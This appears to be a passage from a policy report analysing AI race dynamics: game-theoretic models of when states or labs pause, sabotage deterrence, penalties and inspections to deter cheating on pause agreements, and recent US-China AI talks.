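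Companies also use the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic argues that the United States must restrict chip exports to stay ahead of China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that restrictions help Chinese chip makers and so weaken the American lead. Each company's view of how to win matches its commercial interests, which is a good reason to distrust both when they cite the race but doesn't prove either wrong. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in dropping its pause pledge, but Williams and Freund, who criticised the company on several other points, largely agreed with its reasons.

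## Can such a race be stable, and which rules would hold?

Governments and companies have loosened some AI rules during the race and kept others. Whether the remaining rules last depends partly on whether the race is stable, and people use "stable" in at least three ways.

People who call an AI race stable may mean that it is an equilibrium, in which no competitor gains by changing course alone, though a reckless race can be an equilibrium too. They may mean that it is peaceful, because no state is tempted to attack a rival before falling too far behind. Or they may mean that its rules would survive an attempt to cheat, either because cheating brings no advantage or because others would find out in time to respond. These kinds of stability can conflict. For example, a threat to bomb data centres might stop two states from racing but make war more likely.

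### When would two states both pause?

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often argue that each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dispute this with a model of two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a moratorium.) Four variables determine the outcome:

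- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, compared with how good a safe win would be for one.
- Uncertainty, σ, is how easily luck can overturn a lead.

A state that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a risk it would not run by pausing. With a pause, one of the two states still builds superintelligence eventually, but more slowly and with full precautions.

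Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1), C is 2 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely and an expected payoff of 0.50. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%, but the risk of catastrophe reduces its expected payoff to 0.45, so neither has a reason to break a joint pause. But if one state races, the other can expect 0.13 by racing too and −0.06 by pausing, so it races. Joint pausing and joint racing are therefore both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

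Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In the last case, Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because that is its only real chance of winning. The table shows the results of their formulas for two evenly matched states and for a leader with an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

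| Cost of losing control, C | States level | One state clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Trust problem | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Trust problem | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A higher C moves states towards pausing. A clear lead removes the trust problem, because the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, but it also makes the laggard less willing to pause. Level states can sustain a joint pause when C is above 1.6, while a laggard this far behind joins one only when C is above 3.6. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the threshold for level states from 1.6 to 0.8, and doubling σ has about the same effect.

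### How much the 15% matters

In the model, the assumed risk sets how dangerous racing is. It also sets how much speed a state gains by racing, because the formulas treat every precaution as a loss of speed. The next table varies only the assumed risk, and is again calculated from the formulas for two states that are level, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Risk if a racing state wins | Both race if C is below | Both pause, even without trust, if C is above |
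|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

The trust problem lies between the two thresholds and grows with the assumed risk. More danger makes a joint pause attractive at a lower C, but the extra speed that comes with it makes a state more afraid of being the only one to pause. If the speed gain stays at its 15% level and only the danger rises to 30%, the thresholds fall to 0.3 and 3.1. If only the danger falls to 5%, they rise to 6.8 and 32. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on a link between danger and speed that nobody has measured.

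The evidence also supports the 15% figure only loosely. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which the median forecast for the chance of human extinction is around 5%, and between 38% and 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of a similarly bad outcome. None of these figures is a comparison between a state that races and one that pauses.

Still, the model refutes the claim that racing is always in a state's interest. The claim fails if the potential catastrophe is bad enough and the government believes the risk is real. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly believe this, and cite Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Donald Trump has since revoked that order, so governments' concern can also fall.

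### When rivals hide their progress

States and companies choose more than once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, g, which is slower than a firm's top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

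A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The result depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single rate of disaster:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Even if they could agree to pace forever, each would gain by breaking the agreement.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.
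- In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, each firm gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race, so both would prefer to pace. But a firm that slows down while the other keeps racing gets slightly less than 0.34. A race that is worse for both firms can therefore be an equilibrium, because neither gains by slowing down alone.

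Firms keep to the better outcome because each knows the other would respond to a breach by racing. Secrecy weakens that threat. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only after a delay, when it deploys its model. A cheat can then build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead afterwards. With the numbers above and a constant danger of 0.9, their formula implies that pacing survives a delay of up to 0.61 units of the model's time. At a danger of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09. (These two figures are this reference's own calculation, and the units don't correspond to months.)

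Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found earlier that a race can be more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities, but teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to a cheat, so knowing that a rival is close only makes them less careful. When competitors can respond, the same knowledge lets them punish a breach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which uses a separate model in which firms decide when to stop for good, likewise found that slower information pushes the frontier further into danger.

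An outside evaluator working inside a company can shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR for this role. METR's work at Anthropic is a small example, although Anthropic redacted some of the information, so its rivals learned much less than the evaluators did.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that rival states would sabotage each other's attempts to build superintelligence before they succeeded. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by secretly spoiling a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. If both sides expected this, neither would try to gain dominance. To reduce the danger, they would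 tell each other what would provoke an attack and build data centres far from cities.

States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It adds that a balance based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

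States have difficulty judging how far a rival's AI program has advanced. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives examples of a false alarm and a missed threat. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might count the chips correctly but miss a new design that makes them far more productive. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly surprised senior American officials. A state that fears an attack may also strike first, which gives a rival that expects this a reason to strike even earlier.

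States would also have to agree on what counts as a provocation. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting advanced AI, objects that automation increases gradually, so a state can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. METR's experience supports this objection. Even from inside Anthropic, it could estimate the company's acceleration only within a wide range, and foreign spies would probably know less.

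It is also unclear whether sabotage would stop a project. According to MIRI, the Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. In tabletop exercises, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed both but stopped neither. A delay might not deter a government that expects the winner to rule the world, so the other side would have to threaten something worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

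AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers critics at RAND who call deterrent threats coercive. It argues that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that norms will adapt, as they did to nuclear deterrence. This argument may settle who is to blame, but it doesn't help a government distinguish a bid for dominance from a commercial project, such as a new cloud service. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe it would win a war.

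MAIM is meant to discourage racing by making an attack more likely, so peace depends on intelligence reports. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Those activities are easier to detect, but a government that backed such a limit with force would be threatening war over facilities that both countries already have.

### What would make cheating unprofitable?

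A company has a financial reason to follow a rule if breaking it would cost more than it brings in. This report's own illustration below uses Gan's contest among three labs to estimate how large a penalty would have to be.

If the labs arrive together, each has a 33% chance of winning the prize, commercial leadership. A lab that secretly breaks a common limit and arrives a year early has a 55% chance, so cheating raises its expected gain by about 22% of the prize. If the authorities catch half of all cheats but let them keep their lead, the penalty must exceed about 44% of the prize (22% divided by 0.5) to deter cheating. The table shows the same calculation for shorter leads.

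| Secret lead | Chance of winning | Penalty needed if half of cheats are caught | Penalty needed if 90% are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 10% of the prize | 6% |
| 6 months | 44% | 21% | 12% |
| 12 months | 55% | 44% | 24% |
| Any lead, if the first always wins | 100% | 133% | 74% |

If the prize were worth $1 trillion, a penalty of 44% would be $440 billion. The maximum fine under California's SB 53, which covers less serious breaches, is $1 million. Collecting the penalty would also be a problem, because a cheat that lost the race might be bankrupt. If only winners could pay, the penalty for cheating to gain a year's lead would have to be 79% of the prize.

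Fines fail if the first lab always wins, because the penalty would have to be larger than the prize. Cheating would still be worthwhile even if the government confiscated everything from the cheats it caught, since a cheat would have a 50% chance of keeping the whole prize, while an honest lab has only a 33% chance of winning it. For confiscation to deter cheating, the authorities would have to catch more than two-thirds of cheats.

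Early detection is a better remedy. In Gan's contest, inspectors who stop a cheat after three months reduce its gain from 22% of the prize to 5%. But if whoever is ahead always wins, a three-month lead is as good as a year's, so inspectors would also have to remove the lead, perhaps by making the cheat wait until the others catch up.

The illustration leaves out the extra danger that a cheating lab creates for itself. It also counts only money, though the threat of prison might deter the managers who decide more than a fine would deter their company.

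### Agreements that weaken with time

No court can fine the United States or China, so the main penalty for a state that breaks an agreement is that its rival starts racing again. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks when that penalty is enough to deter cheating. In the model, a leading state and a follower six months behind agree to stop making AI more capable while they continue safety research. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A state that cheats gets 3.2, unless its rival catches it in time, in which case they race and the cheat gets 1. Compared with complying, a cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught. Cheating therefore has no expected gain if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32%.

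That figure is surprisingly low, but it means a state that cheated anyway, perhaps because its leaders misjudged the odds, would succeed about two times in three.

"In time" here means before the follower catches up with the paused leader. A follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead, because it makes most of its progress by copying and has less to copy as it gets closer. But both states keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that started cheating after a year would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months. Inspectors would have to work faster as the pause went on, which would cost more. Under Gan's cost assumptions, the two states would stop finding the agreement worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it means they never agree.

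The AI Futures Project has proposed a joint five-year pause, far longer than any of these limits. An agreement should last longer if it limits new chips as well as research, because slower growth in compute makes it more stable. In Gan's model, an agreement ends after 10.9 months if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. A commitment to match each other's safety research would also help, by making the agreement more valuable to both sides. If inspectors could verify that commitment, the agreement would last 25.5 months in the model.

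A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. China has far less compute than the United States, so its position is closer to the main example, while the leading American companies are more evenly matched.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and on the assumption that governments see a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race. With the 80% risk that the two-country scenario implies, the agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a rival that cheated overtake it than start racing again, and the rival would know this.

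The benefit of a pause also depends on whether the first state to finish can end the danger from its rival's AI, for instance by building a good defence. If it can, a two-year joint pause reduces the risk of catastrophe to 7%. If the follower instead carries on until it finishes its own system, the risk is 79%. Most of the safety in the first case therefore comes from an assumption about what happens after the agreement.

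### Tracking chips and inspecting data centres

Because timely detection matters, inspection is the most important part of any agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes ways to check that chips are where their owners say they are. Inspectors could tour a data centre by live video and choose where the camera goes, or ask an owner at short notice to send back particular chips, which the owner could not do if it had sold them. These methods only detect violations, and someone else must act on them. Export controls would still be useful practice for a treaty.

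*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of such proposals, relies on a single analysis, which found that a hidden facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents could be detected. That is about 1.5% of the compute xAI had at the end of 2025. By the formula used earlier for evaders, a site that stayed at that size to escape notice would need about 21 years to do what a full-speed lab with xAI's compute does in 18 months. On this measure, inspectors could safely miss a few small sites, but not dozens.

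The calculation assumes that the evader's methods stay the same, but chip inspection is weakest when they improve. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a cheat could develop better methods in a small secret data centre and then use them for large training runs in declared ones. Inspectors could look for signs of this in the training data and logs at the declared sites, but they might find it hard to define which improvements break the rules. A limit on computing is therefore easier to verify than a limit on research, which a state might evade even while complying with the computing limit.

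*How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what would happen after a violation. These are the central questions under the penalty test, because an inspector's report deters nobody unless a response follows while there is still time for it to matter.

### Sharing the prize

Making winning less valuable would also discourage cheating. If the three labs in the penalty illustration shared half the prize equally, whoever won, the penalty needed to deter a year's secret lead would fall from 44% to 22% of the original prize. If the first lab always wins, it would fall from 133% to 67%. A fine might then be large enough to deter cheating, at least in principle. Between states, sharing has the same effect as lowering W in the model of Roussel and colleagues, which makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

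A winner powerful enough to ignore courts could still keep everything, the same weakness that Bova, Müller and Harack conceded in the Windfall Clause. States could reduce this risk by sharing benefits during the agreement, such as access to medical or scientific models, so that a state that cheated would lose something it already had.

### Thresholds and waiting periods

Some proposals would let development continue until a model reached a set level of capability or danger, and then require developers to slow down. This avoids slowing development too early. But somebody has to declare that the threshold has been reached, and developers have good reasons not to, as critics observed of Anthropic's old pause policy.

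A rule can also slow development at the wrong time when a foreign rival keeps racing. Gan tested two rules that bind only the leading country. One slows development just enough to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling. The other requires researchers to use an AI model several months older than the newest one. If only the leader is considered, its risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 65% under the ceiling and to 68% under the lag. Once Gan includes the follower, the risk to the world rises from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% under the lag. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous stage.

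A steady limit works better in the same model. If the leading country puts 5% of its compute into research and 25% into safety throughout, the global risk falls to 41% and the country keeps its lead. But the limit can't be too strict. The 0.06% research share that was best for three labs without a foreign rival would let the follower overtake after about 14 months.

These results bear on the legislation that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

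The wait is fairly easy to enforce among American companies, judged by the penalty test. A lab that secretly skipped one would gain two or three months, which raises its chance of winning in Gan's contest by 3 to 5 percentage points. If inspectors caught half of these violations, a penalty of 7% to 10% of the prize would be enough to deter them. But skipping four 90-day waits would give a lab a year's lead, so inspectors would need to catch the first or second violation. Evaluators inside companies are well placed to do that, and they would shorten the delay that makes secrecy profitable in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The power to block training is even more useful because, unlike a fine, it can take away the lab's lead.

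Abroad, the plan has the same problem as any rule that binds only some competitors. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed model when it was released, which is about as long as the plan's wait of 60 to 90 days. This comparison probably exaggerates the danger, since a follower that depends on copying slows down when the leader does. But the wait resembles the research lag that raised global risk in Gan's calculation, and it would come at the same late stage. The plan would be safer if China adopted a similar rule, or if American companies had a lead several times longer than the wait.

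### What the United States and China have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits in autumn 2026. After they met in Washington on 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They did not agree on any limits. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two sides were also going to discuss how to notify each other about AI incidents, and that the American trade representative said there were "no specific new AI developments".

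Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work.

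None of this would make cheating unprofitable, because there is no agreed limit on development to break. The talks may do more for peace. A government that can ask about a strange incident is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, and keeping humans involved gives leaders more time in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep a promise to do so. The Soviet Union built a system to automate part of the decision to launch its missiles, and a weaker state that feared losing its deterrent might do the same with AI.

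Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on chips for Chinese companies. This could help or hurt a future agreement. In Gan's model, the leader has about 12 months to respond to cheating. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity increases that to about 13 months, and halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader increases it to about 15. But a follower that expects to do badly in a race also has less to gain from keeping an agreement that preserves its inferior position. If the leader's expected share of control after a race rises from 50% to 55%, the agreement lasts 10.8 months instead of 18.9.
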